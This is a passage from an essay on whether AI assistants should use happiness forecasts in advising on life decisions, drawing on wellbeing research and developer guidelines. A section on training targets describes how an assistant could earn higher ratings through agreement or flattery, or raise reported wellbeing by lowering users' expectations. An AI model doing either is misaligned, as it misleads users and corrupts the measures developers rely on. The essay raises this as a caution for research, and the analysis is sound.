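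A shared error affects society only if people adopt it. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's launch, and found none that later outcomes couldn't explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than someone struggling with a personal decision has.

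Evidence from everyday choices suggests that AI can make people more alike, but that this depends on how much it knows about them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 people already followed. It favoured the more popular pages, though less so when it had a description of the person. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts. A version of ChatGPT that knew nothing about them made much more conventional choices than they did. A personalised version's choices were less conventional than people's own, but covered a narrower range. An assistant that knows the accountant might therefore avoid giving her the same advice as everyone else, yet suggest fewer kinds of life than she would have considered on her own.

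Cheng and colleagues argue that if many people defer to the same few systems, their decisions will become more alike and the companies behind those systems will gain influence over users' values. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring or lending. They doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they think concern for people's agency can favour either one algorithm or several. The accountant can ignore life advice, unlike a hiring decision, but the UK trial suggests that many people won't.

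## Is self-reported wellbeing the right measure of a good decision?

A forecast of happiness can be accurate and still be a poor guide to a decision. The accountant might rate her life in the new city 7 out of 10 when it is going better or worse than that. Even if the 7 is right, she might have good reason to prefer a life she would rate 6.

### When measures of happiness disagree

Suppose the accountant could live through a year in each city. If she stayed, she would spend 18% of her waking time in a bad mood, mostly because of her manager, 20% with friends and 62% on everything else. If she moved, she would spend 15% in a bad mood, 8% with friends and 77% on everything else. Her mood would average 30 out of 100 during the bad stretches, 85 with friends and 65 the rest of the time.

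average mood if she stays = 0.18 × 30 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.62 × 65 ≈ 63

average mood if she moves = 0.15 × 30 + 0.08 × 85 + 0.77 × 65 ≈ 61

| Measure | If she stays | If she moves | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mood (0–100) | 63 | 61 | Stay |
| Share of time in a bad mood | 18% | 15% | Move |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.0 | 7.3 | Move |
| The year as she remembers it (0–100) | 68 | 64 | Stay |

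Average mood reflects both how good experiences feel and how long they last. *Preferences as fairness judgments* says that the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth defined happiness in much the same way. It also describes the "U-index", the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. Moving gives the accountant fewer bad hours but also far fewer very good ones, and the U-index does not capture that loss. Her life satisfaction rises because she thinks of her career when someone asks about her life as a whole. When she looks back on a year at home, she mainly remembers the evenings with friends.

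Even if all four numbers were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't settle which city is better for her, because choosing among them requires a judgment about what matters in her life.

In national surveys, the satisfaction people report at the time can differ from what they later remember. People in the German panel rated their lives higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in the years before. But when asked in 2022 to rate each of the previous five years, they remembered 2020 as significantly worse. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, suggest that the pandemic temporarily changed what people meant by a high score.

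### When a 7 no longer means the same thing

Some surveys describe the top of the scale as the best possible life and the bottom as the worst. During a lockdown, the best life anyone can realistically imagine gets worse, so an unchanged life is closer to the top. Prati and Senik call this kind of change *rescaling*, and describe it with a formula:

reported score = (satisfaction on the old scale − *k*) ÷ *d*

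Here *k* is how far the worst imaginable life has moved, and *d* is the factor by which the distance between the worst and best lives has stretched. If *k* is 2 and *d* is 1, a person whose satisfaction is 8 on the old scale will report 6.

Suppose the accountant reports 7 both before and after she moves, and her idea of the worst possible life stays the same. Her idea of the best possible life may still have changed.

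| Situation | Best life she can imagine, on her old scale | Reported score | Satisfaction on her old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 10 | 7 | 7.0 |
| After it, among very successful colleagues | 12 | 7 | 8.4 |
| After it, in a city where firms are laying people off | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |

A survey would record no change in either case, although she gained 1.4 points in one and lost 1.4 in the other.

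Adaptation can produce the same answers. Her satisfaction might have risen to 8.4 and then fallen back to 7 as she got used to her new life, with no change in how she used the scale. To look for rescaling, Prati and Senik compare people's ratings at the time with their later ratings of the same period. If the accountant's scale has stretched by a factor of 1.2, she will now give about 5.8 to the year she once rated 7.

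She might also give it 5.8 because she misremembers the year. Prati and Senik subtract an average memory error of 0.12 points, which they estimated by asking people how satisfied they had been two weeks earlier. But it is easier to remember how you felt two weeks ago than a year or more ago. People looking back that far may infer how they felt from their circumstances at the time. Someone who has just married, for example, may decide that she must have been lonely before.

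The correction can change the apparent effect of a decision. Among Germans in the 1980s, reported life satisfaction fell by an average of 0.15 points around the birth of a child. When Prati and Senik assumed the scale had stretched, the effect became a gain of 0.20 points. When they assumed the whole scale had shifted, it became a gain of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. A larger memory error would shrink the gain and could reverse it.

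Prati and Senik also found that life events such as marriage and unemployment explained more of the variation in corrected scores than in reported ones, which they take as evidence for the correction. But the corrected change relies heavily on two ratings from the same interview, so people who believe an event changed their lives can make the ratings fit that belief.

The evidence closest to the accountant's decision comes from a lottery for the right to migrate to New Zealand. According to Prati and Senik, Stillman and colleagues (2015) found that the winners' real incomes rose significantly and that they placed themselves higher than before they migrated, yet they didn't report greater wellbeing than the losers. The winners may have adapted, or they may have begun comparing themselves with New Zealanders and rated their lives more strictly.

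People notice changes in their standards. When Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans to compare their current idea of the best possible life with the one they had five years earlier, 42% said their standard had risen and 20% said it had fallen.

Harrison's *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* uses a different test for rescaling. Harrison reasoned that if people had become happier but gave lower scores for the same level of happiness, low scores should have become worse at predicting that someone would leave a job or a partner. The link between low scores and leaving had stayed the same or become slightly stronger. Readers objected that leaving had probably become easier over the same decades, and that a stretched scale can strengthen the link as well as weaken it.

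Prati and Senik think that both adaptation and rescaling occur, but they don't claim to know how much each contributes. Some of the reported recovery after events such as disability may therefore be a change in how people use the scale. An adviser who says "you'll be back to normal in five years" is relying on evidence that people's answers return to normal, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that their wellbeing does.

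### Can researchers average happiness scores?

Even if nobody's standards change, the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale may represent a bigger difference in happiness than the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this can make it impossible to say which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose a survey in two cities asks people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". The researcher scores the answers 1, 2 and 3. A colleague thinks the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is the bigger one and scores them 1, 2.5 and 3.

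| City | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | 2.35 |
| South | 10% | 75% | 15% | 2.05 | 2.43 |

The northern city scores higher under one scoring and the southern city under the other. Both scorings keep the order of the answers, which is all the survey recorded. No rescoring could reverse the result if one city had both fewer people at the bottom and more at the top. But Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data didn't meet the conditions for a firm ranking. They also point out that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Nearly all the "pretty happy" people in one city might be close to "very happy".

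Some economists accept the objection and look for questions they can still answer with the data. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) compares medians, because stretching part of the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses the time people take to respond. Someone far from the border between "rather happy" and "rather unhappy" should answer faster than someone close to it, so response times provide information about differences between people who gave the same answer.

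*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) offers a more useful reply for life decisions. It shows that, under suitable conditions, researchers can still use ordinary statistical methods to learn something about how a change affects happiness, even when they can't tell which of two groups is happier. This is closer to what the accountant needs, which is the effect of moving rather than a ranking of cities. However, the methods give her only a weighted average of the effects on other people.

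Another approach is to find out how unevenly people space the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, describe a survey that they added in a 2026 revision. They showed 1,127 people in the UK and the US a slider for each point on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. People arranged the sliders so that the distances matched what they had meant when they answered. The researchers then scored how uneven the gaps were:

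unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest possible standard deviation

A score of 0 means equal gaps, and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, which Kaiser and Lepinteur describe as only mildly uneven. But sliders placed at random would have averaged about 0.3, so people's answers weren't all that close to perfectly even.

The same score shows how fragile the comparison of the two cities is. The northern city has 10 percentage points fewer people above the lower step and 15 points more above the upper one, so:

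North's lead = −0.10 × lower gap + 0.15 × upper gap

The north's lead disappears when the lower gap is one and a half times the upper one. That corresponds to an unevenness of 0.2, only slightly more than the survey average, so there is little reason to trust the lead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied this test to about 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. They could reverse about 25% of the results with plausible spacing, and about 60% if they allowed any spacing. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to be reversible. In an earlier paper, Kaiser and Vendrik had concluded that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied.

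The comparison of unemployment with income is the most relevant to advice. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the direction of each effect was fairly robust, but that their relative size could change greatly under plausible spacings of the response scale. An assistant can therefore say with some confidence that losing a job tends to make people less satisfied, but it has much less basis for saying how large a raise would make up for the risk of losing one. Ranking the accountant's options requires the same kind of comparison, between pay and friendship.

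### Do the numbers predict what people do?

If happiness scores are arbitrary, they shouldn't predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using about 700,000 yearly observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for up to 34 years. They checked whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted who would move, separate, change jobs or go into hospital the following year.

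In all three countries, lower satisfaction scores went with more exits, such as moving house or separating from a partner. A single satisfaction score predicted exits better than income, education, employment, family size and other such facts combined in 9 of 12 comparisons, though many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the facts explained 8.9%. Except for separations, each one-point drop in satisfaction went with a similar rise in exits across most of the scale.

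These results are good evidence that people don't pick numbers at random. They are weaker evidence that the gaps between the numbers are equal, because nobody knows whether people's tendency to leave rises linearly with their real dissatisfaction. Someone who has already decided to move may also start to rate her flat lower because of that decision. And the fact that people leave jobs they dislike doesn't show that they were happier afterwards.

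Kaiser and Oswald mostly compared people with their own earlier answers. A separate problem is that one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, which matters whenever an assistant uses other people's scores to predict the accountant's.

### Choosing the less happy option

Suppose the accountant believes a forecast that she will be less happy in the new city, but still wants to go. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied how often people choose this way. They asked people which of two imaginary options they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. In one scenario, the options were an $80,000 job with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours' sleep a night, and a $140,000 job with unusual hours and less sleep.

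People usually said they would choose the option they expected to bring them more wellbeing. Prati and Senik found that this happened in about 80% of cases, and the exceptions, roughly one in five, were systematic. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain people's choices, even after accounting for the wellbeing they predicted.

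A mistaken forecast can't explain these reversals. If people had taken the better-paid job because they underestimated how tired they would be, they would also have predicted that it would make them happier. They might still have been making a mistake, such as choosing the highest salary out of habit. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the other possibility, that researchers have misunderstood what people want.

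These reasons should be treated differently. A broader definition of wellbeing, such as the OECD's, could include purpose. The accountant might care less about status if she thought it over. But a woman who moves home to look after her father may correctly expect to be less happy, and if she is doing it for him, the forecast gives her no reason to change her mind.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may care more about sleep when they really have to give it up. In a real case that Kaiser and Oswald mention, young doctors' rankings of hospitals for their training correlated with how happy they expected to be there.

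People also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of participants would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, and more than 70% wanted to be happier than they were. But the ideal level of happiness tended to be highest in "WEIRD" cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). An assistant that always looks for the happiest option would suit some users' ideals better than others'.

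### What makes a life go well?

Whether the accountant would be making a mistake depends on what wellbeing is. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the main theories into hedonism, desire-based theories and objective-list theories, and philosophers still use his classification.

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, average mood is the best of the four measures in the accountant's table, and she should stay. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. A hedonist can answer that people refuse because they fear the machine or are attached to the lives they already have.

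A milder case raises the same problem. Suppose the accountant's friends find her tedious and invite her only to be polite, and she never finds out. Her evenings feel as good as they would with real friends, so a hedonist must say she has lost nothing.

A desire-based theory implies that she has lost something, because she wanted friends who liked her. It also makes better sense of the people who chose a purposeful option over a happier one. Its weakness is that people want things for bad reasons. The accountant may want the job only because she has misread the contract. Many defenders therefore count only the desires a person would have if well informed, but nobody can observe those. *Preferences as fairness judgments* presents happiness measures partly as a way to avoid such problems, since people choose inconsistently and don't always learn from experience.

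Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This explains why a contented person can still be missing something important. But it also allows an adviser to tell the accountant that her life is going well when she is miserable and wants none of what she has. Someone also has to write the list, and if an assistant's developer does, the same list will shape advice to millions of people who never agreed to it.

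Life satisfaction is a judgement that people can base on their moods, on whether they have what they want, or on what they think a good life should contain. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into any one of these theories. All three kinds of theorist can use it as evidence, but none has to accept it as final.

### Contentment in bad conditions

Self-reports are least trustworthy when people have got used to having very little. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to want only what they can get and to take pleasure in small mercies. Philosophers call the result *adaptive preferences*.

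Suppose a woman's partner has controlled her money and her friendships for fifteen years. She rates her life 7 out of 10 and says she doesn't want to leave. She may feel well most of the time. She may have forgotten how good a life can be, and would once have rated the same life a 5. Or she may have stopped wanting friends because wanting them was painful. An assistant given only the 7 can't tell which of these explains it, and one that tries only to satisfy her stated wishes will help her stay.

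Average life satisfaction scores can stay the same even when people's lives have become worse. Prati and Senik report that average life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. When they corrected for changes in how people use the scale, using people's ratings of how their lives had been five years earlier, satisfaction had fallen by about two points. The size of the fall is uncertain because the surveys questioned different people each time, but few people would conclude from the raw scores that the war had done no harm.

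A hedonist can object to the controlled woman's rating of 7 if it misstates how she feels, but has little to object to if she really does feel well. An objective-list theorist can object in either case because she lacks freedom. But an adviser who may override her contentment could also override anyone else's, including that of a person who is happy with a quiet job and few ambitions. A defender of informed desires would ask what the woman would want if she had lived independently for a year. That may well be the right question, but the year would also change what she cares about.

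### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't base some choices on imagining how each option will feel. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and changes their core preferences. Her main example, in *Transformative Choice* and elsewhere, is becoming a parent.

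Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, set out Paul's argument. People facing a big decision imagine living through each outcome, give each imagined life a value and choose the best. Someone who has never had a child can't imagine what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't give that life a value. Even if she could, parenthood might change what she values, so she might value that life differently as a mother. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, says that this leaves the decision without a value for the experience.

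A woman deciding whether to have a child could ask other people, or an assistant that has learned from millions of them. Paul replies that the woman doesn't know which of the differences between herself and her friends will matter. Paul also thinks that people should make such choices by imagining their own futures, so even a perfectly accurate forecast from outside would leave something out. If people went by the data alone, Paul argues, they should stay childless, because parents report lower wellbeing. Prati and Senik's result on births makes that inference doubtful, because whether births appear to raise or lower wellbeing depends on how one corrects for rescaling.

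Paul's standard for an authentic choice also seems too strict. A patient who accepts an operation because of other patients' results is still making her own decision, even though she hasn't imagined what her recovery will feel like.

Decision theorists can deal with part of the problem by treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty. If a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value parenthood at 9 out of 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at 3, its expected value is 6.6. But this doesn't settle whether she should decide by the values she has now or the ones she will have later.

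Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes using both. He argues that people should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Leaving past selves aside:

value of an option = *w* × value to her present self + (1 − *w*) × value to her future self

Suppose a woman now rates a life with a child at 5 and a childless life at 7. If she has a child, she will come to rate that life at 9, but if she doesn't, she will still rate her childless life at 7. If she gives her present ratings a weight of *w* and her future ratings a weight of 1 − *w*, having a child scores 9 − 4*w*, which is higher than 7 only if *w* is less than half.

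The formula shows what the disagreement is about, but she still has to choose the weights. Someone who gives all the weight to her future self would have to welcome any change that left her pleased with the result, including one she now finds appalling. The calculation also works only if a 9 she reports as a mother means the same as a 9 she reports today, and rescaling is a reason to doubt that.

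Paul suggests that people could ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of whether they will enjoy it. Someone can choose to taste a durian for the first time out of curiosity, without predicting how it will taste. Curiosity seems a much weaker reason for having a child, because the child will still be there long after the parent has discovered what parenthood is like.

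Mathony and Messerli tested whether people forecast transformative experiences less accurately than ordinary ones. They used the studies that asked about general happiness from the 84 that Levine and colleagues collected in 2012. They classified 4 of these studies, with 926 people, as dealing with transformative experiences such as serious illness, and 44, with 4,104 people, as dealing with ordinary ones such as football matches. The average forecasting error was 0.71 standard deviations for the transformative experiences and 0.70 for the ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli conclude that this refutes Paul's main argument.

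That is too strong a conclusion from four studies. The statistical test appears to treat the 5,030 participants as the units of comparison, but the greater uncertainty comes from how few transformative experiences the studies covered. The researchers assume that the two groups of events differ only in whether they are transformative, but an illness differs from a football match in many other ways. They also acknowledge that people may have made their forecasts by thinking about how others react, without imagining the experience themselves.

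The result still counts against a simple version of Paul's view, which implies that people should be much worse at predicting how happy they will be after a transformative event. It doesn't address her point about changing preferences. A woman could correctly predict that she will rate her happiness as an 8 when she is a mother, and still not know whether to trust that rating, because motherhood may change her preferences.

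### Which answers should a developer train on?

A developer can't train an assistant on wellbeing itself, only on something people do or report. In principle, the developer could use ratings of the conversation, reported wellbeing a few weeks later, or whether people endorse their decision years afterwards. Each of these measures can improve without people making better decisions.

| What the developer measures | When | What could raise it without a better decision |
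|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | Within minutes | Agreement, confidence or a pleasant tone |
| Reported wellbeing | After weeks | Relief at having decided, or lower standards |
| Endorsement of the decision | After years | Getting used to the choice, or forgetting the alternative |

Suppose the accountant's AI assistant can either encourage her to accept the job or ask what she would miss. Encouragement may get a better rating that evening, and relief may keep her wellbeing higher for a month. If she then misses her friends for the next five years, only the longest-term measure could show that asking was better. Sharma and colleagues found a gap between approval and later regret, which is consistent with this.

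Measuring wellbeing later avoids rewarding flattery directly, but the follow-up may still come too soon. The UK trial's came after two to three weeks, which was too early to judge a move or a separation. Small effects are also hard to detect. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2.28 points, as in the World Values Survey, a developer would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two versions of an assistant. A company with millions of users could manage that. But one person's later score is very weak evidence of whether a particular answer was good, so it is a poor replacement for a rating after every conversation.

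An assistant trained on reported wellbeing could also learn to change how users interpret the scale. In the earlier example, the accountant gives a 7 to a life she would once have rated 5.6, because she now believes that the best she can hope for is an 8. Telling users that nobody enjoys their job might therefore raise their scores without improving anything else. Lowering expectations is sometimes good advice, since unrealistic standards can make people miserable. But it would be terrible advice for the woman whose partner controls her life, even though it might raise her score too.

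Bond and Lang's objection applies here too. One version of an assistant might make some users very happy and others unhappy, while another leaves nearly everyone fairly happy. As with the two cities, which version has the higher average could depend on how far apart the developer places the answers on the numerical scale.

Endorsement after several years seems closest to what people mean by a good decision, because it lets them count purpose, family and anything else they care about. But people tend to come to accept what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students, for example, liked their prints more when they couldn't swap them. If 85% of people who moved were glad they had moved, and 85% of people who stayed were glad they had stayed, those figures wouldn't help the accountant choose. The problem is worse when a choice changes people's values, because they then judge it partly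 by values it gave them.

Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant would help control for people's general tendency to approve of their own past choices, which should affect both groups about equally. It wouldn't help if one version steered more people into choices that are hard to reverse, such as selling a home. Those people might endorse their decisions more often because they could no longer change them.

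## How should an assistant use a happiness forecast?

If an assistant left happiness out of its advice, the accountant would rely on her own forecast. Psychologists have tested several ways to improve people's forecasts, and an assistant could use them.

### Corrections tested on people

*Surrogation* is predicting one's own feelings about an event from the reports of people now living through it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested it with five-minute speed dates in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. Before meeting a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. According to Time, some women saw his photograph and a short profile that included his height and favourite film, while others saw only another woman's rating of a date with him, from 1 to 100. The second group predicted their enjoyment more accurately. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they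 would feel after another student evaluated them. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how someone else had felt than when they read the evaluation itself.

*My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) reports that 75% of the people in the dating experiment expected the opposite, that the profile would be more useful. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) stretched the findings to holidays, saying that a stranger who has just left a cruise ship can make your forecast 30 to 60% more likely to be accurate. But the dating experiment had only 25 forecasters, and neither experiment involved a cruise.

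Surrogation can work partly because another person's report reflects everything else that was going on. Walsh and Ayton describe an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings accurately, while those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, apparently because they pictured the prize and forgot the task. Similarly, a report from someone who moved for work last year can reflect both the pay and everyday problems such as a broken boiler.

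However, other people may react differently. In a passage quoted by Bownds (2009), a blogger on psychology, Gilbert's team say that surrogation beats imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, and loses when the reverse is true. Suppose people's reactions to a move have a standard deviation of *s*, and the accountant predicts her own reaction from the average of *n* randomly chosen movers:

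typical error = *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

If *s* is 1 point of life satisfaction, one mover's report will typically be off by 1.4 points and the average of ten reports by 1.05. More reports would barely help, because they can't remove the difference between her and the average mover. Suppose her own forecasts run 0.8 points too high and have random errors of 1 point, so they are typically off by about 1.3. She should then trust her own forecast over one mover's report, but not over the average of ten.

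The ten strangers also have to be drawn from everyone who made the same choice, including those who later reversed it. Suppose 100 people move to a city. Thirty rate their lives there at 5 and leave within two years, while the other 70 rate theirs at 7.5 and stay. A survey of only those who stayed would give an average of 7.5, but the average for all 100 is 6.75.

Even good reports may not persuade people. In Walsh and Ayton's first study, 591 people imagined having kidney disease and predicted their happiness a year later, from 1 to 9. Ten real patients had averaged 6.5. People who learned only that figure made the closest predictions, but still expected to be less happy than the patients were. People who learned only about the disease and its treatment made the lowest predictions, and people who learned both fell in between.

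Walsh and Ayton then tried an invented illness, so that nobody could have preconceptions about it, and raised the number of supposed patients from 10 to 1,000. People still discounted the patients' reports, and did so just as much for 1,000 patients as for 10. Some caution is sensible with 10 patients, but people should have been less cautious with 1,000. The accountant may likewise treat a large survey as little better than a few anecdotes. A report on a National Science Foundation grant describes the same reluctance in Korea, and says that people trusted friends' reports more than strangers', though the two were equally useful.

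Nobody in the kidney study went from healthy to ill, so a prediction counted as "accurate" if it was close to what patients said. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of research on illness and disability, concludes that healthy people mispredict patients' wellbeing and that patients also misreport it.

Another correction, *defocusing*, asks people to think about everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert say that it tempers forecasts "to some degree", citing the football fans who considered the rest of their week. For illness, however, exercises that widened people's focus had little effect, while exercises that drew their attention to adaptation reduced the bias (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2005, as summarised by Walsh and Ayton).

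The gap these exercises are meant to close can be large. According to *Decision-making strategies*, dialysis patients in one study rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), while people without the illness guessed 0.39.

Perhaps defocusing worked for the fans because a football result leaves the rest of the week as it was. Dialysis can take four hours a day, three days a week, so it changes the routine that defocusing relies on to put it in proportion. Moving to another city also changes that routine. For the accountant, describing a week may be most useful for finding facts she has left out, and she will need to think about adaptation separately. A general reminder that people adapt would make a forecast about long unemployment worse, since people mostly don't get used to it.

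All of these experiments tested people. The nearest equivalents with AI are Cho and Koshiyama's prompts about probabilities. A prompt that stated the figure, which resembles surrogation, worked much better than one that warned about bias, which resembles the adaptation exercise. These results don't show that the same prompts would improve a forecast of feelings.

### Working through the job offer

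Suppose the accountant asks whether she should take the job, and mentions the salary and her difficult manager but not her friends. The assistant could combine these corrections as follows. The numbers are invented, and show how much moving would change her life satisfaction two years later, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The assistant first asks her to describe an ordinary week in each city, one city at a time, because comparing options side by side can exaggerate the difference between them. Her week at home includes three evenings with friends, whom she would see about one weekend a month if she moved. She had valued the job at 0.8 points, and now estimates that losing those evenings would take away 0.5.

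Next the assistant looks for reports from people who moved a similar distance for a similar job. The reports have to be real, because a model's account of what movers "usually say" is another forecast presented as evidence. Suppose a survey finds that such people were 0.1 points more satisfied after two years than similar people who turned down a move. The assistant gives the survey and her own estimate equal weight, which is a judgement.

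The assistant then adjusts for adaptation. If she will get used to most of the raise but keep missing her friends, the job's 0.8 points might fade to 0.2 while the loss stays at 0.5. It shouldn't adjust the survey result in the same way, because those movers have already had two years to adapt.

| After this step | Job | Friends | Survey of movers | Combined effect of moving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
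| Her first message | +0.8 | Not mentioned | – | +0.8 | Move |
| Describing an ordinary week | +0.8 | −0.5 | – | +0.3 | Move |
| Consulting reports | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | Move |
| Adjusting for adaptation | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | Too close to call |

The last figure slightly favours staying, but the assistant shouldn't recommend staying on that basis. If the errors in the combined estimate have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true effect has an 80% chance of lying between about −0.7 and +0.5, and moving has a 42% chance of making her happier. The result also depends on a guess about how fast she will get used to the money. If the effect of the raise fades only to 0.6 points, the combined effect is +0.1.

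An assistant could honestly reply, "I can't tell which city would make you happier. You'd probably get used to the salary, and I'm less sure you'd get used to seeing your friends once a month." This is more informative than "it depends on your priorities" because it identifies the two things the answer depends on. It also corrects her first forecast without replacing it with an equally confident one.

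With different facts, the assistant could recommend staying. Suppose she has no other close relationships, so she estimates the loss at 1.5 points, and people who left similar friendships ended up 0.9 points less satisfied. The combined effect is then −1.1, and moving has about a 1% chance of making her happier. If her goal is happiness, the assistant can tell her plainly that she should probably stay.

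The assistant should list her other reasons separately. She may want to run a firm one day or live closer to her father, and converting these into happiness points would hide the choice she has to make between them. If the happiness forecasts for her options are close, these reasons could reasonably decide the matter. Levitt's coin-toss experiment can't decide it because its estimate of how moving affects happiness was too uncertain.

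There may also be a better option than either. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends that an AI challenge how someone has framed an important decision, and ask whether they should gather more information or consider more options. The accountant could ask the new firm for two days a week at home, or look for a nearby job with a better manager.

A reversible trial could provide information that no forecast can. If she could learn the true effect before deciding, she would move in the 42% of cases where moving is better, and gain about 0.36 points on average in those cases:

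value of finding out ≈ 0.42 × 0.36 ≈ 0.15 points

A trial could be worth at most this much more to her than staying, so it makes sense only if it costs her less. Renting a room for a month while keeping her flat might qualify.

But her feelings after a month in the new city would be those of someone who hadn't yet adapted. She might enjoy the novelty and the first payslip, or spend four lonely weekends and go home just before making a friend. The trial is a better test of facts, such as the commute and her colleagues, than of how she will feel in two years. She should write down beforehand what she expects, since people misremember their predictions. If she moves permanently, keeping the option to return may make it harder to settle, as the option to swap prints did for the photography students.

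The procedure is less useful for someone wondering whether to leave a partner. Surveys can show how people felt after separating, but not how they would have felt if they had stayed. A trial separation can change the relationship it is supposed to test, and the assistant has heard from only one of the two people. Unless the user has described danger or something equally decisive, the assistant should usually say that it can't predict which choice would make them happier. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't try parenthood first.

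Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on dates and illnesses, but no one knows whether the whole procedure leads to better decisions. It also takes time, and someone choosing between two similar flats doesn't need it.

### What developers want their assistants to do

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer the question about breaking up with a boyfriend, and summed up its approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding". It also promised new behaviour soon for high-stakes personal decisions. The post is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers today, because it was a product announcement and OpenAI has since retired the only model named in it, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT.

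OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the revisions. An October 2025 revision added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and whose examples include relationship advice. The latest version as of late August 2026, dated 18 August, clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which might include "I'd be so much happier on that salary".

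OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. If declining to give a verdict on a relationship is only a default, a user could get one by saying "I've thought it through, just tell me what you'd do." OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. In an earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to avoid steering users with an agenda, but also to clarify their assumptions and give critical feedback. An assistant that only lists pros and cons would meet the first requirement more easily than the second.

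Recent product changes encourage both directness and caution. A February 2026 update was meant to put the most important information first when people ask for advice, and a March update was meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of setting rules for particular questions. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, and warns against defensive caution. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

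OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than OpenAI's 2025 post suggests. Both want their assistants to give honest feedback and leave the decision to the user. But OpenAI's post identifies a type of question that ChatGPT shouldn't answer, whereas Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. A specific rule is easier to check, though a general principle adapts better to unusual cases. Both approaches would allow the reply to the accountant suggested above.

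### Is AI advice better than a stranger's?

How much people lose when an assistant is cautious depends on where else they can get advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared AI with one common alternative, an online forum. They took 50 posts from a Reddit community about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and human resources staff. They didn't know where the replies came from.

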